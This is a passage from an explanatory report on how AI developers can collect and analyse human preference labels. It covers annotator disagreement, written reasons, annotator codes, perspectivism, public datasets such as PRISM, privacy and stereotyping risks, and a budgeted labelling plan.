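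The researchers counted an answer as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation on second reading. In one item, annotators read that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and judged whether inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered "false" because the text gives the cost as 5 or 6 cents, but later rejected that explanation, presumably because 5 or 6 cents is only the lowest price. The answer therefore counted as an error, even though two of the other three annotators accepted it.

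| | Explanations left | Different answers per item | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by their own author | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by at least two of the other three annotators | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

About 15% of the different answers were errors by the authors' own standard. But many items still had more than one answer after checking, so careful people can disagree for reasons that they and others accept. The original labels contained both kinds of disagreement, and no one could tell them apart from the votes alone.

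Part of the rise in agreement is automatic, because removing answers that most people reject leaves answers that most people share. Annotators also saw everyone's explanations during the check, so some may have given in to the group instead of finding a mistake. This would matter more for values than for reading comprehension. In the business-plan example, someone who chose the gentle reply because they thought the plan was sound could discover that they had misread it. But if they chose it because harsh verdicts make people stop listening, they haven't misread anything, and a majority vote on their explanation could remove a minority view. It seems safer to let annotators withdraw their own reasons and to use other people's checks only for claims of fact.

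Explanations can also show that people gave the same answer for different reasons. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the explanations from this dataset and a similar one, LiveNLI, into eight types of reasoning, such as "the text doesn't mention it" and inference from general knowledge. When four annotators all gave the same answer, two of their explanations were of the same type 76% of the time in the first dataset and 62% in LiveNLI. When the four gave three different answers, the figures were 50% and 54%. In LiveNLI, then, annotators who all agreed on the answer were only a little more likely to share a type of reasoning than those who gave three different answers.

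People who reasoned in the same way usually gave the same answer, but those who agreed on an answer often had different reasons. The categories partly explain this, since "the text doesn't mention it" naturally leads to the answer that the question is open. The same reason could still lead to different answers. Two annotators noticed that a text didn't say whether an author's hunches were realistic. One concluded that the question was open, and the other that the claim about unrealistic hunches was false.

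The same may be true of the sixty votes for the blunt reply. Some people may want honesty above all, some may want to save the person's money, and some may just like short answers. They agree on this pair but would split over a long, honest reply, so a developer who knows only their votes can't predict how they would judge it. But Hong and colleagues studied a task about the meaning of sentences, and nobody has shown that reasons for value judgments vary as much.

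### Are the reasons made up afterwards?

Asking for reasons assumes that people know why they chose, which psychologists have good grounds to doubt. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and people described differences that didn't exist. Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people reason mainly to justify them afterwards.

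Wu tested whether this happens when people compare AI responses. Fifty participants each chose the better response in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. When they had to justify a choice, a new page showed only the response they had supposedly picked. For four of the pairs, it showed the one they had rejected. Participants didn't report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, but then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer is a planet.

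This is strong evidence that a plausible written reason proves little. Participants could produce one for a response they had turned down a moment earlier. But the experiment probably overstates how little people know about their choices:

- Participants could no longer see the two responses side by side when they wrote their reasons.
- A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that this wasn't the response they had chosen. Complaints about its quality didn't count.
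- About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some justifications fitted the original choice better than the displayed one.
- The texts were unfamiliar and the participants had little at stake. In an earlier experiment on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

The best contrary evidence comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In each of three studies, about 240 people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine features. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The average correlation between these reported weights and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted only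 0.44 for homes.

People might have inferred their weights from the choices they remembered, as an outsider could from seeing those choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so people seem to know something about their own choices that others can't see. Many participants in the studies of homes used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations excluding these participants were still 0.75 and 0.82.

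These findings don't transfer directly to the business plan. Choosing a home or a film isn't a moral question, the participants had the features listed in front of them, and the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they chose. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no questionnaire or test predicted who would be accurate. Still, the two sets of results are compatible, because people may be able to report which listed criteria guided them over many choices but invent a reason for a single choice between unfamiliar texts. This favours asking for short scores on named criteria while both replies are on the screen, rather than a free explanation later.

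Scores can also hide a conflict the voter felt, because someone who already prefers the blunt reply may rate it higher on everything, including kindness. A developer could check for this by having people who haven't voted score the same replies. If nearly all of them find the gentle reply kinder and the voter doesn't, the voter's kindness score may just reflect their overall preference.

Developers can also check stated priorities against later votes. Suppose an annotator says that honesty counts twice as much as kindness. With scores of +3 for honesty and −2 for kindness, the blunt reply is ahead by 2 × 3 − 2 = 4 points, so a vote for it is consistent with the stated priority. On another pair, with scores of +1 and −3, the kinder reply is ahead by 3 − 2 × 1 = 1 point. If the annotator repeatedly votes for the more honest reply in such cases, they may care more about honesty than they say,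 or they may follow a rule that honesty always comes first. The check requires a fair number of judgments from the same person, and it can mislead when someone's weights change from case to case, as they did for some of the kidney participants.

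## Recording who gave each judgment

To check an annotator's stated priorities against their votes, a developer has to know which votes are theirs. Many datasets don't record this. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators in HH-RLHF, but the dataset doesn't show who made which. A developer who wants to do better can record three kinds of information:

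| Record | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous code | "Annotator 57" on every vote by the same person | Measuring how consistent people are and finding people who answer alike |
| Background facts | Country, age, politics, whether the person has run a business | Comparing groups and checking whether annotators resemble the system's users |
| Stated values | "I want the truth, even if it hurts" | Testing whether people's priorities explain their votes |

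### Linking one person's answers

Suppose the hundred annotators from the business-plan example also judge a second case. Someone shares a weak first novel, and the AI system again gives a blunt reply or a gentle one. The blunt reply again wins by 60 to 40. If annotators want the same thing in both cases, their linked answers would look like this:

| Population | Blunt both times | Blunt on the plan only | Blunt on the novel only | Gentle both times |
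|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild consensus | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| Split population | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Internal conflict | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Without annotator codes, the developer sees two 60–40 votes in every row. Adding the codes reveals the two firm camps, because nobody switches sides between the two votes. The covariance between the votes is 0 for the mild consensus, 0.96 for the split population and 0.16 under internal conflict. A retest would give the same values for τ, but here people can't repeat an answer from memory because the second question is new.

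Unlike a retest, this method can miss lasting differences between people. If their views on novels were unrelated to their views on business plans, two firm camps on each question would produce the same table as the mild consensus. A strong link between answers does show that people differ in some lasting way, but that difference could be a taste for short replies rather than a belief in honesty.

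With more questions, an algorithm can search for the camps. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) first give each person a score for each response, which is the number of times they chose it minus the number of times they rejected it. Someone who picks the blunt reply over a moderate one and over a gentle one gives it +2 and the other two −1 each. The algorithm groups people with similar scores, then fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group.

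The counts work better than the raw votes because there are far fewer of them. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, most of which any one person never sees, but need only a hundred counts. In the paper's model, using counts cuts the noise about tenfold and hardly changes the distance between groups. When there are about as many people as responses, the number of votes needed from each person grows with the square of the number of groups, but only slowly with the number of responses. The proof assumes groups of equal size, a known number of groups, and a single list of responses that everyone judges. Chatbot annotators usually judge responses to different prompts, so an analyst would first have to describe the responses by shared features such as bluntness.

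### A national vote of 49 to 48

Background facts can reveal a split even when each person answers only one question. Chua and colleagues cite a telephone survey of 1,605 Malaysians aged 18 to 30, conducted by the pollster Merdeka Center in April and May 2024. Malays and other indigenous groups, known together as Bumiputera, receive preferential treatment in areas such as university admissions and public jobs. The survey asked whether these privileges should continue or everyone should be treated equally regardless of race and religion. Nationally, 49% chose the privileges and 48% chose equal treatment. Fitting a reward model to these answers would give a score gap of ln(49/48), or about 0.02, which is what answers from people who didn't care would give.

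Further figures come from the newspaper Malay Mail (2024) and from Fulcrum's *Beneath Polarisation, Malaysia’s Youth Have Common Yearnings for Fairness*, a commentary by the researcher Lee Hwok-Aun:

| Respondents | Continue the privileges | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 49% | 48% |
| Malay | 73% | 24% |
| Chinese and Indian | 7% | 92% |
| East Malaysia | 33% | 65% |
| East Coast of the peninsula | 75% | 22% |

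These figures give a minimum for persistent disagreement (τ), which must be at least the variance of the group averages because differences within groups only add to it. If answers favoring the privileges are coded as +1 and answers favoring equal treatment as −1, the average is 0.49 for Malays (57% of the sample), −0.85 for Chinese and Indian respondents (28%) and, by subtraction, about −0.2 for everyone else. The variance of these averages is about 0.35, out of a total variance of 0.97 in the answers. We can therefore attribute at least a third of the variation to lasting differences between people, even though each person answered only once.

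The same calculation works for the business plan. Suppose half the annotators have run a business and vote 75–25 for the blunt reply, while the rest vote 45–55. The total is still 60–40, but τ must be at least 0.09. The annotators therefore can't all have the same 60% chance of choosing the blunt reply. If both halves voted 60–40, the minimum would be zero and the developer would have learned nothing about τ.

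Background facts also show how much a result depends on who took part. Suppose a labelling company recruited a pool that was 30% Malay, 60% Chinese or Indian and 10% other. If each group answered as it did in the survey, support for equal treatment would rise from 48% to about 68%. A developer who knew the make-up of the pool could correct for this by weighting each group's answers to match its share of the population. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, recommend this standard survey technique for preference data, along with recruitment quotas for each group. Weighting works only if the annotators from a group resemble its other members.

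Ethnicity and region don't determine anyone's answer. In the survey, 24% of Malay respondents chose equal treatment, and Merdeka Center's programme director, Ibrahim Suffian, told Malay Mail that 52% of urban Malays lean that way. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless urban Malays were less than half of the Malay sample. Suffian may have been citing the figure for all respondents in the central region, which is also 52%.

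Lee warns that the either-or question may overstate the conflict. In a 2022 survey by the same organisation, about half of Chinese and Indian respondents agreed with being patient about Malay privileges for the sake of national unity, and only about a third wanted to abolish them immediately. Some Malays who chose the privileges may also have nothing against equality. In 2024, 51% of them thought government programmes benefited the rich and well connected, while 36% thought they benefited ordinary Malays. Knowing who chose each option doesn't show how far apart the two sides are, or whether a third policy would satisfy both.

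### What perspectivists ask for

Under perspectivism, researchers would routinely keep records like these when building datasets. Valerio Basile, Federico Cabitza and colleagues set out the programme in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021), arguing against settling each item by majority vote. Perspectivists want researchers to publish unmerged labels and, according to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), to test models against individual people's answers. Many also build models that predict each annotator's answers.

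Papers distinguish weak from strong perspectivism but define the terms differently. According to *Perspectivist Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Simona Frenda and colleagues, the weak form stops at collecting and analysing unmerged labels, while the strong form also uses them to build models. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) describes a weak approach as one that may consider several viewpoints but still reduces them to one label. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), weak perspectivists think that there is one correct answer and that some annotators get closer to it, while strong perspectivists accept several valid answers to evaluative questions but only one to factual questions.

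Under the survey's definitions, a weak perspectivist would publish the hundred business-plan votes with annotator codes and study who agreed with whom. A strong perspectivist would train a model to predict the 60–40 split or each person's vote. *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews* (2024) also describes a "radical" version, which here would mean training a separate model for each of the hundred annotators.

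One objection to keeping every label is that it preserves mistakes as if they were points of view. Xu and colleagues want to protect human variation as an end in itself, but they accept that separating it from error is a practical problem. One safeguard is to judge annotators by their consistency instead of their agreement with the majority. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) defines reliability this way. This protects unpopular views, but it doesn't catch someone who makes the same factual mistake every time. Chew and colleagues offer a test of whether a task behaves as if it had one shared answer or a different answer for each annotator, which could help a developer decide whether to merge the labels.

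A model of an individual annotator also needs enough labels from that person. In a review of earlier work, *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that models of individual annotators match and sometimes beat majority-vote models. However, in one project on moral judgments, each annotator had provided so few labels that predictions varied widely from one annotator's model to the next.

These models also work worst for people who give unusual ratings. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) had 15 algorithms predict held-out ratings from 46 English datasets. The more often an annotator's ratings differed from other people's ratings of the same text, the larger the prediction errors tended to be. A developer who adopts individual models to protect minorities may therefore serve those minorities least well. But people who answer at random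 also disagree with others often, and no algorithm could predict their answers. The disagreement score can't distinguish them from people with firm but rare opinions, so we don't know how much of the effect concerns real minority views.

### What the large datasets found

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that few datasets used to include information about annotators' identities, but that more have appeared since 2024. Two of the largest for general chatbot preferences are PRISM and Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and their colleagues at Meta built:

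| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Written explanations | Usually one per conversation | For 44% of comparisons |

PRISM has all three kinds of record, since its participants also described in their own words how an AI system should behave. But only one person judged each prompt, so the data can't be used to compare two people's judgments of the same pair of responses. Community Alignment allows that comparison on the prompts that many people judged. In a third dataset, DICES, several annotators from varied backgrounds judged each conversation, but only on whether the chatbot's answers were safe.

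Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for group differences in what PRISM participants said they wanted. After adjusting for other traits, men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for a friendly, caring system. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they tested many values and traits without prior hypotheses. Participants also wrote only what came to mind, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

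Stated values don't always match behaviour either. The researchers checked the facts in 50 PRISM conversations and found two cases where the user had chosen the response with the most mistakes. These users may not have noticed the mistakes, but votes like theirs would still reward errors.

Before building their dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. Three took different positions on a value, such as secular, traditional and balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. The researchers scored each participant by averaging the positions of that person's chosen responses, leaving out the default answers. In every country, scores clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share of people favoured each combination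 of values. A developer would therefore learn little about a user's values from nationality alone.

Some of this spread is probably due to chance. Each person made only about seven relevant choices per value dimension. With so few choices, even if everyone chose at random among the three positions, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1.

The survey team also found that recording who voted helps little if the responses don't differ in ways people care about. When 21 language models wrote sets of four responses in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values. That share rose to 60% when the researchers asked the models for four responses representing diverse values. If an AI system wrote only gentle replies to the business plan, the data would not show that one camp wants bluntness, however carefully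 the developer recorded who voted.

### Whose ratings train the model

Who the annotators are can change how a trained model behaves. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered categories, so they probably describe differences in odds, not in average scores.

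They then trained seven language models separately on ratings from each group, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings showed about 5 points more emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar.

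This is good evidence that the choice of annotators affects the result, but it doesn't show that one group gives better feedback. Conservative and Black participants had rated the same responses as more emotionally aware, so they might have liked the models trained on their own ratings more than GPT-4o-mini's scores suggest. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how each group would have rated the trained models.

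### Groups set in advance and groups found from answers

Background facts often predict individual judgments poorly, so many people doubt that they are worth recording. In Ali's data, agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same problem appears in PRISM, where 23% of participants asked for a friendly, caring system. If half the participants were men, a gap of 12 points would mean that about 17% of men and 29% of women asked for one. That is a clear difference between groups, but most people in both groups didn't ask for one, so knowing someone's gender wouldn't change the best guess about whether that person did.

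The Malaysian survey is a counterexample. Guessing each respondent's answer from their ethnic group would be right about 76% of the time, compared with 49% for guessing the national majority's answer every time. The question was about ethnic privileges, so respondents had a direct stake that depended on their ethnicity. There is no similar reason to expect ethnicity to predict whether someone wants a blunt verdict on a business plan. Whether they have run a business might be a better predictor.

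The facts that matter about a rater may change from item to item. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, which models how different audiences react to political images, criticises research that relies on one demographic trait at a time. When it included several traits together, the trait that best explained the disagreement varied between images. A developer who records only age and gender could easily miss the relevant trait.

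Finding groups from people's answers avoids having to guess which background traits divide them. In the split population, the sixty and the forty might contain the same mix of ages, genders and political views. Every background group would then vote 60–40, so comparing those groups would not reveal the split. The linked answers about the plan and the novel would still show both camps.

An algorithm set to find two groups this way will return two, even if people's views vary smoothly. The five-country survey suggests this could happen in practice, because people's scores had a single peak near the middle instead of forming separate clusters. The groups may also reflect something trivial, such as a preference for long answers. A developer can hold back some of each person's votes and check whether the groups predict those votes better than a single model does. New users also have no group until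 they answer some questions, whereas a developer may know their country from the start.

A developer can combine the two approaches by first finding groups from the answers, then checking whether their members differ in background or stated values. If one group consists mostly of people who have run a business, the developer has a possible explanation for the split and knows what kind of person to recruit more of. If the groups don't differ in either, they may still be real, but the developer will have to ask users what they want.

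### Privacy, small groups and stereotypes

All of these records make annotators easier to identify. An anonymous code hides a person's name but links everything they wrote and chose. Background facts add to the risk. If a developer divided Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators by five countries, two genders, six age bands and five ethnic groups, the 300 categories would hold 12 people on average, and some might hold only one. Publishing broad categories and keeping the full details separate from the votes reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

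Leaving out background facts doesn't fully protect people either, because their answers can hint at those facts. In the Malaysian survey, about 85% of those who chose to continue the privileges were Malay, compared with 57% of the whole sample. Annotators could reveal less by judging fewer items. In the study by Lowmanstone and colleagues, predictions were not significantly worse for people who had given fewer ratings. But that doesn't prove that extra data makes no difference, and linking answers to find camps requires several from each person.

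Small groups are a statistical problem as well as a privacy problem. Indian respondents made up 7% of the Malaysian sample, or about 112 people, so an evenly divided answer from them has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The same share of a hundred annotators would be seven people, and one of them changing their mind would move the group's result by 14 points. Merging small groups makes the estimates more stable but can hide the differences the developer wanted to see. It is usually better to recruit extra people from a small group and then weight their answers down when estimating the overall result.

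The most serious misuse is to treat a group's average as a fact about each member. A chatbot that treated every young Malay as a supporter of the privileges would be wrong about roughly a quarter of them. One that judged women's business plans more gently because women in PRISM asked for kindness more often would withhold frank advice from many who wanted it. Lowmanstone and colleagues use no demographic data because of concerns about using it to predict behaviour, so their algorithms learn from annotators' ratings instead.

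A developer who doesn't collect background facts can't tell whether a system serves some groups worse than others. Some voting rules that protect minorities also depend on knowing who belongs to them. A reasonable compromise is to use background facts to recruit annotators and check results across groups, but to rely on users' own requests when deciding how to answer each user. In PRISM, 12% of participants asked for a system that adapts to the situation or the user, and about 1% explicitly said they didn't want it to adapt to them.

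## Choosing which labels to collect on a fixed budget

Few developers can afford to have many people judge every pair of responses twice, with scores and reasons. The labels differ in cost and in how they tend to go wrong. The table gives each label's cost as a multiple of the cost of one forced choice, including the time to read both responses. The figures are rough estimates for short replies.

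| Label | What the developer learns | Rough cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More annotators per item | How evenly people divide | 1 per extra person | Firm camps look the same as people who waver |
| Repeats | Whether people keep their answers | 1 per repeat, plus a wait of days or weeks | People remember their first answer or don't come back |
| Extra answers | How many people see a tie or can't compare | A few seconds | People press them to save effort, or ignore them |
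| Criterion scores | Which trade-offs each person sees | 0.5 to 1 for two or three criteria | The form omits a criterion that matters |
| Written reasons | What people think decided their vote | 1 to 2 | People make up a plausible reason afterwards |
| Annotator codes | Which answers come from the same person | None | Linked answers make people easier to identify |

Most projects should include extra answers and annotator codes because they cost so little, but reasons are expensive. In *Modeling human preference*, the data-labelling company Toloka describes one of its own projects, in which annotators applied five criteria and wrote a short justification. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes on average, and some responses took several minutes just to read. At 10 to 15 minutes each, 10,000 tasks would take roughly 1,700 to 2,500 hours.

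Some projects collect detailed labels and then discard the detail. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 team asked annotators to grade their preferences on four levels, then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the rest. In the paper's experiments, reward models learned better from graded labels than from A-or-B labels, and including some ties also helped.

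### What public datasets already record

It makes sense to check existing data before paying for more. *Who and What?* (2026), which supports perspectivism, warns that collecting many labels per item could shut out research groups with little funding, and argues that they can still learn a lot by reanalysing published datasets. Six public datasets compare as follows:

| Dataset | Several annotators per item | Annotator codes | Repeats | Ties | Criterion scores | Reasons |
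|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 per pair | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | – | – | Equal scores | Yes | – |
| PRISM | No | Yes | Accidental only | Equal scores | Once per conversation | Usually one per conversation |
| PluriHarms | About 100 | Yes | Similar prompts only | No comparisons | Harm only | – |
| DICES | About 70 or 123, depending on the version | Yes | – | No comparisons | 16 aspects of safety | – |
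| Community Alignment | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Yes | – | – | – | For 44% of comparisons |

A dash means that Zhang and colleagues, Ghafouri and colleagues, and other researchers who have analysed the dataset don't mention the feature, so the data may still contain it.

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come closest to what the business-plan question needs, because several people judged the same responses. MultiPref also records whether a preference was slight or significant. Its 189 annotators judged about 225 examples each, while HelpSteer2 used roughly 1,000 people who judged about 75 each. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with the most disagreement and, as Xu and colleagues point out, gave only average scores. The individual scores came out later, so developers may want to check which version they have.

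The main thing missing from existing preference datasets is planned repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets lack repeated items. Even PRISM has repeats only where someone happened to get the same response to the same prompt again, which is most likely with greetings and other trivial exchanges. Equal scores are also a poor substitute for a "cannot compare" button.

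### How many judgments one question needs

Saravanan and colleagues derive how many judgments are always enough to choose correctly among denoising the votes, personalising the system and querying further. The developer sets one cut-off for α, the no-preference share, and another for τ, persistent disagreement. If α is above its cut-off, the developer queries further. Otherwise, the developer personalises if τ is above its cut-off and denoises if it is below.

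The numbers depend on the margin, which is how far the true values lie from the cut-offs. If both cut-offs are 0.4, all three populations in the business-plan example have a margin of at least 0.2. For a margin of 0.2, one question and a 5% chance of error, the sufficient numbers are:

- judgments with a "no preference" option: (2 / 0.2²) × ln(6 / 0.05) = 50 × 4.79, or about 240
- repeat pairs: (32 / 0.2²) × 4.79 = 800 × 4.79, or about 3,800
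- ordinary forced choices: (128 / 0.2²) × 4.79 = 3,200 × 4.79, or about 15,300

A repeat pair takes two judgments, so the total is about 23,000 judgments for a single question. The no-preference share takes few judgments to estimate because the developer only has to count how many people press the button, whereas estimating τ means subtracting one uncertain quantity from another.

These figures are upper bounds, and a real project needs far fewer labels. They rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any pattern of answers, including the least favourable. The formulas also require each estimate to be within half the margin of the truth, although any error smaller than the full margin would still lead to the right action. That stricter requirement alone makes the figures four times as large as necessary.

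For a 60–40 question, the usual normal approximation gives sample sizes of about 25 judgments with the extra option, 110 repeat pairs and 200 forced choices. In the simulation by Saravanan and colleagues, 512 forced choices and at most 64 of each other label per question worked well, even though the margin was only 0.13.

Small samples also bias the simplest estimate of τ, which is too low by (1 − μ²)/n on average, where n is the number of forced choices. With ten votes on a 60–40 question, the bias is almost 0.1. The paper gives a correction.

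Even the smaller figures require about 450 judgments per pair of responses, or more than two million for 5,000 pairs. Developers therefore have to pool similar pairs. They might group 25 pairs in which a blunt reply competes with a gentle one, collect a few repeat judgments on each, and estimate the average τ for the group. The average can mislead, since a value of 0.48 could mean that every pair partly splits people, or that half the pairs have firm camps and the other half have none. But pooling is affordable because only a small calibration subset needs repeats.

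### A plan for 10,000 judgments

Suppose a developer has 5,000 pairs of responses and can pay for the equivalent of 10,000 forced choices. One way to spend the money is to start with a cheap label on everything and collect expensive ones only where people disagree:

| Stage | Pairs | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 5,000 | One forced choice each, with an annotator code | 5,000 |
| 2 | 250 chosen at random | Ten new annotators each, with "tied" and "cannot compare" buttons | 2,500 |
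| 3a | Up to 100 that divided the ten | Four new annotators each, who vote twice, two weeks apart | 800 |
| 3b | The same 100 | Criterion scores and a short reason from those four, after their second vote | 800 |
| 3c | 50 that did not divide the ten | Four new annotators each, who vote twice | 400 |
| Reserve | | Fixing the form, or more labels where results are unclear | 500 |

*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a strategy that collects one label for every image, then keeps adding labels to the image whose correct label is least certain. This works if each image has a correct label. But when a question splits people evenly, more votes may never produce a clear answer, and the strategy could spend much of the budget on that question. Collecting a fixed number of votes per pair avoids this.

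Ten votes per pair is a compromise. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models on sentence pairs each labelled by 100 people, using from 3 to 100 of the labels per pair. About ten labels per item gave 87–95% of the possible improvement in predicting how people's answers divide. Learning to rank items by how much people disagree about them took 20 to 50 labels per item. Kohli expects these numbers to differ for other tasks.

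The first few labels collected for an item matter most. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) predicted how one annotator would label the emotion in a line of dialogue from other annotators' labels of the same line. In all three datasets, a second label improved the prediction only about a third as much as the first.

In stage 2, the developer could call a pair divided if neither response gets eight or more of the ten votes. A pair that truly splits people 60–40 has an 82% chance of meeting this test. A pair that splits them 80–20 still has a 32% chance, so some of the selected pairs will be less contested than they look. Annotators diverged on 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref. These rates suggest that between 60 and 100 of the 250 pairs might qualify, although those studies defined divergence differently.

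The repeats should come from new annotators. The developer picked these pairs because their votes were divided, so reusing those votes would make the disagreement look larger than it is. The new annotators should also have the extra buttons. If "no preference" counts as 0, the covariance of a person's two answers still equals τ.

With 100 pairs and four people on each, the developer would know the average τ to within about 0.1. For a group of 25 similar pairs, the margin would be about 0.2. That group would also have 250 stage 2 judgments, which meets even the strict bound for α.

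The results for a single pair are only weak evidence. If the business-plan question split people into two firm camps, all four annotators would repeat their first vote. If there were a mild consensus instead, each would have a 48% chance of switching, so all four would repeat their vote only about 7% of the time.

These margins assume that no single annotator judges too many of the pairs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) looked at how many people should rate each item when researchers compare AI models. On DICES, by one measure, the best number rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis tracked each rater's behaviour across items. Someone who is stricter than average on one conversation is probably stricter on the next, so their ratings provide less new information than the same number of ratings from different people.

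### Signs that the plan is failing

The developer should decide in advance what would count as failure. Several results would be reasons to stop and change something:

- The new annotators in stage 3 mostly agree with one another. The ten votes in stage 2 then picked out chance divisions, and the developer needs more votes per pair before paying for reasons.
- People switch as often on the 50 agreed pairs as on the divided ones. People should rarely change their minds about pairs that nearly everyone judges the same way, so this suggests carelessness or a confusing form.
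- Annotators press "cannot compare" on pairs with an obvious answer, or never press it at all.
- Many people don't return for the second vote. Those who do may have firmer views than those who don't, which would make τ look too high.
- Scores and reasons don't help to predict how the same people vote on other pairs.

If only ten or so of the 250 pairs divide people, the plan is unnecessary, and the rest of the money is better spent on new pairs.

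Screening annotators beforehand is unlikely to prevent these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explain almost none of the variation in how consistently they rate harm, so the developer has to test annotators to find the inconsistent ones.

### More items or richer labels?

The plan gives up a lot of variety, because the same money would pay for one vote on each of 10,000 different pairs. Some evidence favours spreading the votes that way. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget for human ratings, rating a set of documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

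The best choice depends on what the developer wants to measure. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, fitted a simulation to real datasets and looked for the smallest budget that could reliably tell a better model from a slightly worse one. For a dataset of toxic comments, they scored the models in two ways:

| Measure | Ratings needed | Ratings per comment |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model matches the most common human answer | 2,500 | 1 |
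| How closely the model matches the full division of human answers | 1,000 | 120 |

On the first measure, extra ratings per comment didn't help. The second required fewer ratings overall, but nearly all went to the same few comments. At 120 ratings per comment, a thousand ratings cover only about eight comments, hardly enough to represent everything people post. The simulation doesn't capture this problem well because it draws every comment from the same simple distribution. Pandita and colleagues also didn't collect new data to check their results.

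Both papers are about comparing finished systems, and neither trained a reward model on the ratings. Still, they suggest that a developer who only wants to know which response most people prefer should spend nearly the whole budget on new pairs. That developer could not tell from single votes whether the 40 people who chose the gentle reply to the business plan really preferred it. A developer who might personalise the system or write a third reply needs to know that, so a fifth of the labelling budget goes to stage 3 to find out.

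Fatigue is another argument against rich labels. Tired annotators may give every criterion the same score or write the same reason each time. Toloka limited its annotators to 30 tasks a day, mainly to keep a few very active people from dominating the data, but at 10 to 15 minutes each, 30 tasks still take five to seven and a half hours. Annotators also drop out between repeats, as participants did over the many sessions of the kidney studies. Fewer should drop out with a single repeat, but the developer should still recruit more than four annotators per pair.

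Targeting can reduce the cost if the developer can predict where people will disagree. *Who and What?* suggests using known patterns, such as which kinds of text divide which kinds of people, to decide where extra labels would help most. When Wen and colleagues chose which lines in their emotion data should get more labels, this worked better than treating all lines alike in two of the datasets but made no difference in the third. A developer who tries targeting should keep part of the stage 2 sample random to be able to tell what the targeting missed.

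### Can AI annotators stand in for people?

AI judgments are much cheaper than human ones, but ten votes from one language model can't replace votes from ten people. Asking one model the same question repeatedly, like asking one person repeatedly, measures how much its answers vary, not how many people belong to each camp.

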